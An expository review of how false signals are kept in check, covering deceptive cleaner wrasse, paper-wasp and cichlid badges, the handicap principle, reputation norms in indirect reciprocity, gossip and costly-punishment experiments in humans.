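Good service in full view can also mislead bystanders. Binning and colleagues describe how "biting cleaners", which often bite large clients, can still attract them. The cleaner strokes a small resident fish with its fins, a massage that cleaners normally use to calm a client after a bite or persuade it to stay. Larger fish see the small one getting good service, come closer and get bitten. This is tactical deception, as the cleaner is using massage outside its normal context.

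A cleaner can't feed while it massages a client, but small clients offer little food anyway. Like a drongo, the cleaner could learn the trick simply because doing so brings good meals.

Of 47 cleaners observed in Egypt's Ras Mohammed National Park, five were biting cleaners. About half of their encounters with small residents consisted only of massage. The encounter after a massage ended with a jolt 70 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 55 per cent. Massages were no more common than expected after a bite, which counts against the innocent explanation that a biter was trying to make peace with a bitten client and massaged the wrong fish. Clients avoided the biters more often than they avoided other cleaners, so the trick had limits.

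The deception works because a bystander judges the cleaner by how it treated its last client, whatever that client's size. A large fish that considered only how the cleaner treated other large fish would be harder to fool.

Hunger also affects how cleaners treat clients. Pinto found that well-fed cleaners caused fewer jolts, even though they depend less on their clients. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* also found better service from well-fed cleaners, both on the reef and in experiments with real clients. In experiments with plates, however, being well fed made cleaners hold back only when the temptation to eat the preferred food was low.

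Binning and colleagues raised cleaners' apparent need for energy by injecting them with cortisol, a stress hormone, and compared them with cleaners injected with salt water. The fish came from two Australian reefs, one with three times the density of clients. On the busier reef, where cleaners usually behave better in front of an audience, those given cortisol massaged small clients more and bit large clients more often than small ones. Cleaners from the quieter reef, where audiences seem to have no effect, cheated more when given cortisol, especially on small clients.

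This suggests that cleaners learn to use good service as bait only where bystanders judge them. The evidence is tentative, because two reefs can differ in many ways and the result for massage was only marginally significant. The gap between large and small clients on the busier reef arose mainly because cleaners bit small clients less, so large clients may have been no worse off than usual. Binning and colleagues acknowledge that hungry cleaners may have used massage to gain access to bystanders without deceiving them.

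## Status badges in wasps and cichlids: what makes a false signal expensive

In some populations of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, a queen's face shows how well she fights, so rivals can judge her before she has done anything. The front of the face is yellow with black spots, and queens with more and wavier spots tend to beat queens with fewer, smoother ones. Biologists call such a mark a status badge. It benefits both wasps because the weaker one can give way without a fight she would have lost.

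The badge takes few resources to grow. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale, who described it in 2004, estimated that the black on the face accounts for only about 1 per cent of a wasp's pigment. A weak queen with a strong queen's face could presumably scare off rivals that would beat her in a fight. Selection should therefore favour the bold pattern in weak wasps too, until every queen has it and they all ignore it. According to *Rank crime and punishment* (2004), a commentary in *Nature*, this hasn't happened because wasps punish the wearers of false markings.

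### Painted faces

Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* describes how Tibbetts used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' faces more "broken" (spottier and wavier) and others less so. False patterns aggravated fights, but paint that left the natural pattern unchanged did not.

A wasp can't know what a painted rival used to look like, so Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether wasps recognise a false face by comparing it with the rival's behaviour. They collected queens around Ann Arbor, Michigan, early in the nesting season, when competition is intense. They painted some faces to resemble the boldest quarter of the population. They also gave some wasps six doses of methoprene, which mimics the wasps' own juvenile hormone and makes them more dominant. Each treated wasp then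 spent two hours with an untreated stranger of about the same weight. There were 81 contests, about 20 for each combination of face and behaviour.

| Face | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Little aggression from the rival, stable ranks |
| Stronger | Unchanged | More aggression, and ranks more likely to switch |
| Unchanged | More dominant | No extra aggression, but more contests left unsettled |
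| Stronger | More dominant | Little aggression, stable ranks |

The wasps in the last row had as much false pattern as those in the second row but suffered no penalty, because they acted as strong as they looked. Rivals were responding to a mismatch between face and behaviour. Understating her strength also put a wasp at a disadvantage, since rivals were slower to submit to a queen that behaved more dominantly than she looked.

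Attacking a bluffer takes effort, and selection won't favour punishment that doesn't benefit the punisher. Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that a rival attacks just to find out how strong the other wasp really is, and that the harm to the bluffer is a by-product. A queen whose opponent looks strong but acts weak may win a higher rank by fighting on than by trusting the badge. She would then benefit from punishing, as the male cleaner wrasse does when he chases his partner.

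However, if wasps always tested each other, the badge would not prevent any fights. Tibbetts and Izzo cite earlier experiments in which wasps judged rivals by the face alone, accurate or not, in short contests over things of little value, but challenged them in longer contests and when more was at stake. A weak wasp with a bold face could therefore bluff successfully when little is at stake, and whether bluffing benefits her overall would depend on how many of her contests are like this.

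A later experiment suggests that the penalty outlasts the fight. According to Science Focus' *Paper wasps punish rivals with poker faces*, opponents attacked wasps with dishonest faces more and harassed them for longer. Juvenile hormone, which is associated with fertility and dominance, fell in the bluffers and rose in the wasps that beat them. This drop could reduce a bluffer's later rank and reproduction, although hormone levels are only indirect evidence of how many offspring she will have.

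### Plain faces in Italy and Spain

The badge may not exist in much of the species' range. Green and Field note in *Interpopulation variation in status signalling in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus* that the evidence for it comes from recently established North American populations. In Italy, *On status badges and quality signals in Polistes dominulus* (Cervo, Dapporto and colleagues, 2008) found no relationship between a wasp's face and her size, rank, health or chance of surviving the winter. Larger wasps, however, were more likely to survive and to become dominant. *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, a study of wild wasps in southern Spain, also found that the markings did not predict rank, survival or reproductive success.

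One set of Spanish results is more ambiguous. Zanette and Field (2009), in *Cues, concessions, and inheritance*, worked out the hierarchies on 53 nests and found a correlation between facial pattern and dominance. It was no longer significant once they controlled for other factors, such as how closely the wasps were related.

A mark that is a poor guide to strength could still influence rivals, so a more direct test is whether Italian wasps respond to it. In *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population*, Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues (2018) offered future nest-founders two patches of food, each guarded by an odourless dummy wasp with a different facial pattern. They also presented dummies to queens defending their own nests. The facial pattern made no difference in either experiment.

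*Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011) reports facial measurements from six populations in the United States, Italy, Hungary and Ukraine. Italian wasps had the least broken patterns, and many queens in Italy and Spain have plain yellow faces. Italian wasps were also the smallest of the four populations measured for size, with heads averaging 3.05 millimetres across, compared with 3.68 in Michigan and New York. Wasps carrying parasites had less broken patterns than healthy ones, which doesn't fit Cervo and colleagues' findings.

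Tibbetts and colleagues think much of this variation reflects how well the wasps developed, because a larva's diet influences its adult face. So a weak queen may have a plain face partly because she was badly fed, and not only because a bold one would get her attacked. Punishment may still explain why selection doesn't favour larvae that grow bold faces on a poor diet.

The painting experiments are good evidence that rivals enforce the badge's honesty in Michigan. Where wasps ignore facial markings, as they seem to in Italy, a false badge would give a weak queen no advantage, and her rivals would have no reason to attack her for it.

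### A fish that can switch its signal on and off

A wasp keeps the same face throughout her adult life, but the Princess of Burundi cichlid, a fish from Lake Tanganyika, can darken or pale a black stripe on its face within seconds by moving pigment inside its cells. These fish live in strict hierarchies made up of a breeding pair and up to 25 helpers. In *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (2017), Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues staged fights over territory between 20 pairs of fish, each matched for sex and size. The losers' stripes had turned pale by the end. A dark stripe at the start did not predict the winner, so the stripe seems to show whether a fish is currently prepared to fight rather than how well it would do. Bachmann and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a true status badge.

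They then darkened the stripes of some fish, paled those of others and gave a third group a sham treatment. Each fish was put in front of a mirror, because cichlids attack their own reflections. Fish with darkened stripes attacked 2.6 times as much as fish with the sham treatment, and fish with paled stripes attacked 1.5 times as much. Those with darkened stripes also attacked sooner. If a dark stripe simply frightened rivals, fish with darkened stripes should have attacked least. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that cichlids detect and punish false signals of both strength and weakness.

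The mirror makes that conclusion less secure than the one about wasps. The altered stripes were darker or paler than any stripe in the untreated fish, so the fish may have been reacting to a strange face. A reflection also attacks whenever the fish does. When a fish with a darkened stripe attacks, it sees a dark-striped rival attacking back, so it has no mismatch between signal and behaviour to detect. A reflection can't be hurt either, so the experiment counted attacks without measuring how much they would harm a dishonest fish. Pairing altered fish with real opponents, as Tibbetts and Izzo did with wasps, would be a better test.

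### The handicap principle

In these experiments, any penalty for a false signal comes from the receiver. In the most widely cited theory of honest signals, the burden comes from producing the signal. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi set out to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train, which seem to make their owners less likely to survive. Darwin had treated this danger as a side effect, arguing that such ornaments can spread if they bring enough matings to outweigh it. Zahavi argued that the danger is the reason the ornament works. A male who survives despite a handicap has demonstrated his quality, whereas any male could fake a signal that added no handicap, and females would learn to ignore it. Zahavi later extended this "handicap principle" to all signals, arguing that they must be wasteful to be reliable.

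In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) trace how this initially unpopular idea became the standard explanation. The turning point was a mathematical model Alan Grafen published in 1990. In the model, strengthening a signal by a given amount reduces a low-quality male's fitness more than a high-quality male's. Each male does best by signalling at the level that suits his own quality, so females can judge males by their signals. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that any signal of quality must be a handicap.

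Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model does not show that honest signals must be wasteful. High-quality males in the model signal strongly because they gain more from it than they lose. This fits a different idea that Zahavi proposed in 1977, that males adjust their signals to their condition and to the risks they can bear. Grafen and his critics agree that a strong signal must have a worse balance of gains and losses for a low-quality sender, but they disagree about whether a high-quality sender must also give something up to produce it.

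The difference affects what researchers should measure. Many have looked for ways that signaling harms honest animals, often without finding any. Even the peacock's train doesn't seem to hinder movement, and males with longer trains take off faster. This is a problem for Zahavi's theory, but it provides little evidence about how much a false signal would harm a low-quality male.

### Why an equal cost does not keep a signal honest

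Suppose that being taken for a strong fighter is worth V to any wasp, and that wearing a bold badge costs a strong wasp cₛ and a weak one c_w. Only the strong will wear it if

cₛ < V < c_w.

Suppose V, the value of wearing the badge, is 10. If the badge costs a strong wasp 1 and a weak wasp 12, the strong gain 9 by wearing it and the weak would lose 2, so the badge is honest and its wearers bear little cost. If it costs both types 6, both gain 4 and wear it, and rivals learn nothing from it. If it costs both types 12, neither wears it. An equal cost, however high, can't make the badge honest, because it would have to be below 10 for strong wasps to benefit and above 10 to deter weak ones. But if the weak wasp's cost stays at 12, the badge remains honest even when the strong wasp's cost is zero, or negative because the badge is useful to her in some other way.

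Pigment costs both types about the same, so the difference has to come from somewhere else, such as rivals. Suppose the pigment costs any wasp 0.1, and rivals challenge the wearer of a bold badge in a share t of contests. A strong wasp wins the challenge but uses up 2 in fighting. A weak wasp gets nothing and loses 30. On average, the badge is then worth

10 − 2t − 0.1 to a strong wasp, and

10(1 − t) − 30t − 0.1 to a weak one.

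If rivals challenge in 40 per cent of contests, the badge is worth 9.1 to a strong wasp and −6.1 to a weak one. At 20 per cent, it is worth 9.5 and 1.9, so a weak wasp gains by bluffing. Bluffing stops being worthwhile at just under one challenge in four, just as any other lie does once detection is likely enough. Rivals that look out for mismatches can challenge weak wasps often and strong ones much less, which further reduces what strong wasps lose by signalling honestly.

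Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a more general version for signals that vary continuously, such as a chick's begging. The sender uses its signal to ask for an amount z of something the receiver controls, such as food. The receiver does best to give an amount ẑ, which depends on the sender's quality, q. Let B(z) be the sender's benefit from receiving z. With no other consequences, a sender would usually gain by asking for more than ẑ. Számadó and colleagues worked out which functions T, added to B, would make ẑ the sender's best request as well. Leaving out higher-order terms, which don't affect the result near ẑ, they have the form

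T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)², with ε > 0.

The term with B′ cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more, and the last term makes any departure from ẑ a loss. Near ẑ, the sender's total fitness comes to

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²,

which is highest when z = ẑ. D(q) is what the signal itself does to an honest sender's fitness. It raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak, so it can be negative (a cost), zero or positive (a benefit), and honesty is still the sender's best choice.

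In Grafen's model, survival and mating success multiply rather than add, so the terms are no longer independent. Even so, honest signals can cost the sender nothing or even benefit it. Számadó and colleagues explain that such models produced only costly signals because they made two extra assumptions. They assumed that the lowest-quality senders don't signal and bear no cost, and that the cost always rises with the strength of the signal. Both assumptions may be realistic for some animals, but they build the conclusion into the model.

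The proof shows that honest signals can persist even when they barely reduce the sender's fitness, but it does not show that a population will evolve them. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that senders and receivers may instead settle into a partly or wholly dishonest equilibrium.

### A test with students

Because it is hard to change how much an animal loses by signalling, Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the theory on 196 students in Budapest in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022). In each round, a sender was told they were "high quality" or "low quality" and chose one of two meaningless symbols. A receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to hand over a resource. Senders of either type earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one. The students played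 20 rounds under each set of rules they tried, with new partners and roles every round.

The experiment separately varied two costs that the handicap principle treats as one. The first was the price a high-quality sender paid for the "high" symbol, which was 100 forints, zero, or minus 100, meaning that the sender received money for using it. The second was how much more the high symbol cost than the low one. This difference was zero for both types of sender, 1,500 for both, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Only the last meets the condition above, since the prize of 1,200 lies between 200 and 1,500.

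| Extra cost of the high symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

The price that high-quality senders paid for the high symbol had no significant effect on honesty. Signals were honest 60 per cent of the time when the symbol cost them money, 57 per cent when it was free and 59 per cent when they were paid to use it. Signalling was most honest when the extra cost was much higher for low-quality senders and high-quality senders made money from the high symbol, which is the opposite of a handicap.

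Even so, 71 per cent is well short of the full honesty the theory predicts. Most of the shortfall came from high-quality senders failing to use the high symbol, rather than from low-quality senders lying. By the last rounds, more than 90 per cent of low-quality senders were using the low symbol, but only about 65 per cent of high-quality senders were using the high one. Twenty rounds may have been too few for them to learn that using it benefited them. Students also switched between roles, which may have encouraged them to make honest signalling work for everyone. This could explain why signals were somewhat honest even when the high symbol cost both types 1,500.

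The experimenters charged low-quality senders the extra 1,500 whether or not the receiver believed them, whereas a bluffing wasp suffers heavily only if a rival challenges her. The students' results therefore support the claim that unequal costs keep signals honest, but they don't show that receivers will impose those costs themselves.

### Severe and milder punishment

In Clark and Kimbrough's simulation, inspired by paper wasps, the agents do punish false signals. The 3,000 agents belong to three castes of different fighting strength, and 85 per cent of them start out signalling deceptively. A weak agent can signal that it is stronger than it is, and a strong one can pretend to be weak. The stronger caste wins any fight, and within a caste the richer agent wins. The winner always knows whether the loser's signal was false. Under the severest rules, a winner from the weakest caste takes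 25 per cent of an honest loser's resources but 50 per cent of a deceptive loser's. The shares are 50 and 75 per cent for the middle caste, and 75 and 100 per cent for the strongest. As with the wasps, punishing makes the punisher better off.

Under these rules, deception almost disappeared over two million encounters, and the middle caste became entirely honest. When Clark and Kimbrough halved the settings, deception still disappeared in the middle caste, but many deceivers remained in the weakest caste and about a third of the strongest caste signalled falsely. At a tenth of the original settings, deception in the weakest caste stayed at around 85 per cent for the first 1.8 million encounters, and the strongest caste didn't change.

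Milder punishment is not the only possible explanation for this, because Clark and Kimbrough also scaled down the agents' starting resources, the losses from fleeing and the losses of honest agents. Strategies spread in the model only when new agents replace old ones. In the strongest caste, this happened about 10,000 times in an average run under the harshest rules, but only about once under the lightest. With so few replacements, deceivers could hardly become rarer, so the lightest runs are very weak evidence on whether a small penalty can deter lying.

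The halved settings are more informative because selection was still removing deceivers from all three castes. It acted slowly on the strongest agents, probably because they can lose only to richer members of their own caste and so are seldom penalized for a false signal. In these runs, deceivers among the strongest agents had three to four times the resources of the honest ones.

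## Gossip and third-party punishment in human experiments

A wasp that attacks a bluffer may gain rank, but people who punish a cheat often get nothing in return and may start a feud. Telling others about the cheat is usually easier and safer, and if they then refuse to help the cheat, he can lose more than any one victim could take away. This is how indirect reciprocity restrains cheats. Fish that watch a cleaner wrasse only have to react to what they see at that moment, but people also act on conduct they did not see, so they need a way to keep and share a record of it.

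### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, reduced that record to a single number. Every player has a public score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps someone and falls by one when they refuse. A player with strategy k helps anyone whose score is at least k.

In one simulation, 100 players began with random strategies. Each generation had 125 random meetings, about 2.5 per player, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. By generation 166, every player had the strategy k = 0, which means helping newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

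This works only if people know enough about each other. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the recipient is a defector, and they know a recipient's record with probability q. A player who gives help as often as she asks for it earns b − c per exchange. A defector saves the cost, c, but gets help only from people who don't know his record, which is worth (1 − q)b. Helping is therefore the better strategy when

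b − c > (1 − q)b, that is, when q > c/b.

The condition is the same as the one for tit-for-tat, except that the chance of knowing a stranger's record replaces the chance of meeting again. If b = 3 and c = 1, people must know the records of more than a third of strangers.

Cooperation didn't last when Nowak and Sigmund let some offspring adopt a random strategy. Players who helped everybody gradually replaced discriminating players, since there were few defectors left to discriminate against. Defectors then returned and exploited those helpers until discriminating players took over again.

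### Refusing to help a cheat

A more basic flaw of image scoring is that refusing to help a cheat lowers one's own score. Suppose Anna, whose score is zero, refuses to help Ben, who never helps anyone. Her strategy requires this, but her score falls to −1. Carla, who uses the same strategy and looks only at the score, then refuses to help Anna, and Carla's score falls too. Anna would have done better to protect her score by helping Ben, so the people best placed to sanction a cheat have a reason not to. Honest mistakes start the same kind of chain, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) cites several models in which such mistakes stop image scoring from keeping cooperation stable.

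The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule that avoids this. Everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing, as Manfred Milinski explains in his review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. Anna can therefore refuse to help Ben without losing her good standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) favour a stricter rule in *Stern-Judging*, under which she would lose it by helping him.

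| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad person | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad person | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Pacheco and colleagues simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own rule for judging conduct. Within a tribe, people copied the strategies of those who earned more. Tribes also came into conflict, and the losers' rule shifted towards the winners'. Stern judging was the most successful rule. Pacheco and colleagues attributed this to its clarity, since it prescribes one right action in every encounter and a person with a bad reputation can regain a good one with a single correct act.

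It is less clear which rule people use. Milinski and colleagues tested this by secretly instructing one player in each group never to help. The others' choices fitted image scoring better than standing, perhaps because standing requires people to remember who refused whom. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) suggests that people neither praise nor blame someone for refusing to help a bad person.

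### When observers disagree

In Pacheco and colleagues' model, one witness judges each act and everyone else adopts the verdict. People who judge for themselves will sometimes disagree, and under stern judging a single mistake can cause lasting damage. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) use a three-person example in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* to illustrate how this starts.

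Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay all think well of one another. Eli helps Dana, but Fay misreads what happened and decides Eli is bad. When Eli next needs help, Fay refuses. Dana and Eli, who both think Eli is good, now consider Fay bad, so Dana refuses to help Fay. Fay, who thinks she has done nothing wrong, decides Dana is bad too.

Under stern judging, only another mistake can end this quarrel. Each time Eli helps Dana, Fay sees him helping someone she considers bad and thinks worse of him. Under simple standing, Fay approves of Eli helping anyone, so she thinks well of him again the next time he helps Dana. She then helps Eli, which restores her reputation with him and Dana, and Dana can make peace by helping Fay.

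The same thing happens in large groups. Suppose a share p of observers think well of a recipient, and each observer misjudges the donor with probability e. Under stern judging, if the donor helps, the people who approve are the ones who already thought well of the recipient. Allowing for mistakes, the share who think well of the donor is

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p.

So opinion about the donor is at least as divided as opinion about the recipient was. If e is 5 per cent and everyone approves of the first recipient, 95 per cent approve of the person who helps him and 90.5 per cent approve of the person who helps that donor. After ten such steps the share is 67 per cent, and after twenty it is 56 per cent. A refusal only swaps those who approve with those who disapprove. In the long run, half the group thinks well of any given person, whether that person helps others or not, so defectors do as well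 as anyone. But under simple standing, everybody approves of help whoever receives it, so approval returns to 95 per cent each time a donor helps, however divided the group was before.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki checked all 16 rules that depend on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Simple standing could resist invasion by every other rule as long as the ratio of b to c was neither too low nor too high, but stern judging never could. The only other stable rules were shunning, under a narrow range of conditions, and the rule that considers everybody bad. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) studied the "leading eight", rules that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. They found that most of these rules fail to evolve when opinions are private and observers make mistakes, and that the few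 that do evolve don't sustain full cooperation.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) models a human population in which reputations are shared and the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost. People in the model cooperate about 96 per cent of the time under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. When opinions are private, a rule close to stern judging produces almost no cooperation, but one close to image scoring still produces a moderate amount because observers who ignore the recipient's reputation can't disagree about it.

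Gossip can bring opinions back into agreement. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) analyses a model in which people exchange opinions after each round of play. With no gossip, everyone relies on private judgement, and with unlimited gossip, everyone agrees. Cooperation requires a critical amount in between. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* proposes that a public body could also align opinions by announcing who is in good standing. Another remedy, from *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, is to give people graded scores, so that one misjudged act doesn't turn a good reputation bad.

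People can agree and still be wrong, however. If everyone believes a false story about Eli, they will all refuse to help him and think well of one another for doing so.

### How people respond to gossip

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) tested whether gossip can replace first-hand knowledge. In 14 groups of nine, students decided whether to give money to one another and wrote comments about how others had behaved. They wrote more positive comments about people who had given more, and readers were more likely to help someone after a positive comment than after a negative one. The comments also influenced readers who could see the person's actual record, even though the comments only described that record. A liar may therefore be able to sway even people who can see the facts.

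The team suggested that people are safer when they hear several reports, and tested this in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (2008). In the experiment, 132 students in Kiel and Vienna played in 11 groups of 12. A donor could pay €1.25 to give another player €2. Students gave 59 per cent of the time over six rounds, then read other players' records and wrote comments of up to 50 characters. Each student then decided three times whether to help the same unidentified person, after seeing that person's record, one comment, or comments by three different writers.

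Donors who read three comments followed the recipient's actual behaviour more closely than donors who read one. On the fitted lines, with three comments, the chance of getting help rose from about 16 per cent for someone who had given once in six rounds to 84 per cent for someone who had given every time. With one comment it rose from 26 to 75 per cent, and the results were more scattered. When donors saw the record itself, it rose from 37 to 80 per cent. If anything, then, people were harder on stingy players after reading three comments than after seeing the facts.

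The researchers also planted comments to test the effect of one that disagreed with the rest. Students helped significantly more when two or three positive comments accompanied one negative comment than when the proportions were reversed. A single false report therefore had little effect when most reports were true.

That protection depends on the reports being independent. If each writer is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent writers is right about 90 per cent of the time. If two of them just repeat the third, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. The students wrote only about people they never played with, so they had nothing to gain by lying. The experiment therefore shows that readers can average out careless or unrepresentative comments, but it doesn't show whether they can resist an organised smear.

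Gossip has similar effects outside the laboratory. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (2021) collected more than 5,000 reports of gossip that 309 people in the Netherlands had sent or received over ten days. People changed their opinions of others because of what they heard. When their opinion of someone improved, they were more willing to help that person and less inclined to avoid them. These are the participants' own accounts, and the researchers could not check whether the gossip was true.

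### What keeps gossip honest

*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information. Whether it does depends partly on whom the gossiper cares about. Suppose a cheat is looking for help, and a gossiper can either warn the potential helper or praise the cheat. If the praise works, the helper loses c and the cheat gains b. Let r be the weight the gossiper gives to the helper's interests and t the weight given to the cheat's. Ignoring any risk of exposure, false praise is worthwhile when

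t × b > r × c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the gossiper will tell the truth only if the helper matters to them more than three times as much as the cheat does. Praise from a cheat's brother is therefore weak evidence that the cheat deserves help. A rival, for whom t is negative, has the opposite motive and may speak badly of someone who does deserve it. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* analyses such motives through fitness interdependence, the extent to which one individual's success depends on another's. It also notes that gossip takes little effort but carries some risk, since its target may find out who has been talking.

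A gossiper's own reputation is also at stake, because a listener who acts on a false report may later discover the truth. The condition under which lying benefits the liar therefore applies to gossip too, and a malicious lie about someone the listener will never meet is unlikely to be detected. Listeners can compare sources, and the 2008 experiment suggests they benefit from doing so. But Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, found that repeating gossip also makes it more believable, which a determined liar can exploit. A later experiment reached the conclusion in its title, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022).

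### Paying to punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) reports the best-known experiment on costly punishment. In it, 240 students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 money units per round to keep or contribute to a common pot. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 to each member, so it earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off, and free-riders gained. In six of the 12 rounds, players could also pay one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed every round, and no two players met twice.

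About three-quarters of players contributed five units or fewer in the last round without punishment, while about three-quarters contributed at least 15 in the last round with it. Most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones.

The punishers could not expect to profit, because the groups changed after each round. A player who kept all 20 units gained 12 by doing so, and the others could cancel that gain by spending four units between them. If the free-rider then contributed everything in the next round, each of the other members of the new group got eight units, but the punishers got nothing from it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment largely to anger at free-riders.

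These punishers had lost money to the free-rider, but in 2004 Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested people who had lost nothing. One player had 100 points and could share them with a second player who had none. A third player watched and could spend some of their own 50 points to take away three times as many from the first. Almost two-thirds of these third parties punished unequal division, and they punished more heavily the less the first player shared. In a similar experiment with a cooperation game, up to about 60 per cent of third parties punished defectors. Victims who were given the same power punished considerably more heavily than third parties did.

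### Gossip compared with punishment

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared the two sanctions directly. They recruited 265 Americans online to play four rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners each round. Each player started every round with ten points. The experimenters doubled the group's contributions and divided the total equally among its members. Over the four rounds, each player would earn 80 points if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

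Some players could send free notes about group members to those members' next partners. One wrote, "This person only donated half their amount. Probably kind of a jerk". Others could spend one point to deduct three from another player. Of the remaining players, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

| | With gossip | Without gossip | With punishment | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
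| Average contribution per round | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Total earnings | 64.3 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 65.0 |

The effect of gossip on contributions was just short of statistical significance, and punishment had no significant effect overall, although it seemed to help in the last two rounds. The effects on earnings were much clearer. Players who could only punish earned almost 15 points less than those who could neither punish nor gossip. Adding gossip to punishment recovered 13 of those points, partly because people punished less when they could write a note instead.

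Everyone then played a trust game with new partners, without gossip or punishment. An investor could send up to ten points to a partner, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. People who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 points on average and returned 40 per cent of what they received, compared with 6.4 points and 32 per cent for the others. Earlier punishment made no significant difference to the amounts sent or returned. Gossip may therefore have built habits or expectations that lasted after it ended, though the trust game had only two rounds.

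The comparison favours gossip in some ways. The notes cost nothing, and communication of any kind may encourage people to cooperate. Four rounds also gave punishment little time to raise earnings. In a 2008 experiment by Gächter and colleagues, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not when the game lasted 50 rounds, because cooperation became so reliable that they rarely needed to punish anyone. But gossip might have done better with stronger consequences, since Wu and colleagues' players could not refuse to play with a known free-rider. Wu and colleagues cite work by Feinberg et al. (2014) in which gossip raised cooperation more when groups could exclude people.

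### Punishing the lie itself

The players in these experiments free-ride openly, like the honest defector in the donation game, and others punish them for being selfish. Testing whether people punish lying requires holding the selfish act constant and changing only what the person said beforehand.

Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness tested whether people punish broken promises in *Truth or Consequences* (2003). Before two people played a game, one sent the other a message about which move the sender intended to make. After seeing the result, the recipient could pay to reduce the sender's earnings. Recipients were much more likely to punish an unfavourable move if the sender had promised a different one. The move cost them the same amount either way, so the extra punishment was for the broken promise.

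In 2007, Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz let receivers punish senders who had misinformed them about the payoffs in a game. Most participants fell into two groups. One group pursued their own earnings and never punished. The other told the truth more often than self-interest would predict and frequently paid to punish senders who had deceived them. If this pattern is general, enforcement depends on people who are already fairly honest and are willing to pay for it.

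Yohsuke Ohtsubo and colleagues reported in *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment* (2010) that bystanders would give up money to penalise someone who had been dishonest. Such penalties matter because a lie, like a wasp's badge of status, is easy to produce.

In all three experiments, participants learned for certain whether somebody had lied. The results therefore provide some evidence about the penalty for a detected lie, but none about the chance of detecting one.

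### Who pays for enforcement

If punishment deters free-riders, everyone in the group benefits, but only the punishers pay for it. Someone who contributes to the pot but leaves punishment to others therefore earns more than someone who contributes and punishes. Economists call this second-order free-riding. If people copy whoever earns the most, punishers should become rarer until free-riding is profitable again. Groups can also punish people who fail to punish, but the members who do so have to pay for that too.

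Punishers also don't always choose the right targets. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Boston and Melbourne, players almost always punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Athens and Muscat, players punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contributions about as heavily as they punished free-riders. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to fewer than six in Athens. Some of the punishment of cooperators was probably revenge, since the groups stayed together for ten rounds and free-riders could guess who had punished them. Like mistaking honest senders for liars, punishing cooperators makes good behaviour less rewarding.

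Fear of revenge can also stop people from punishing. In an experiment published in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let players strike back at whoever had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. They became less willing to punish free-riders, and contributions fell.

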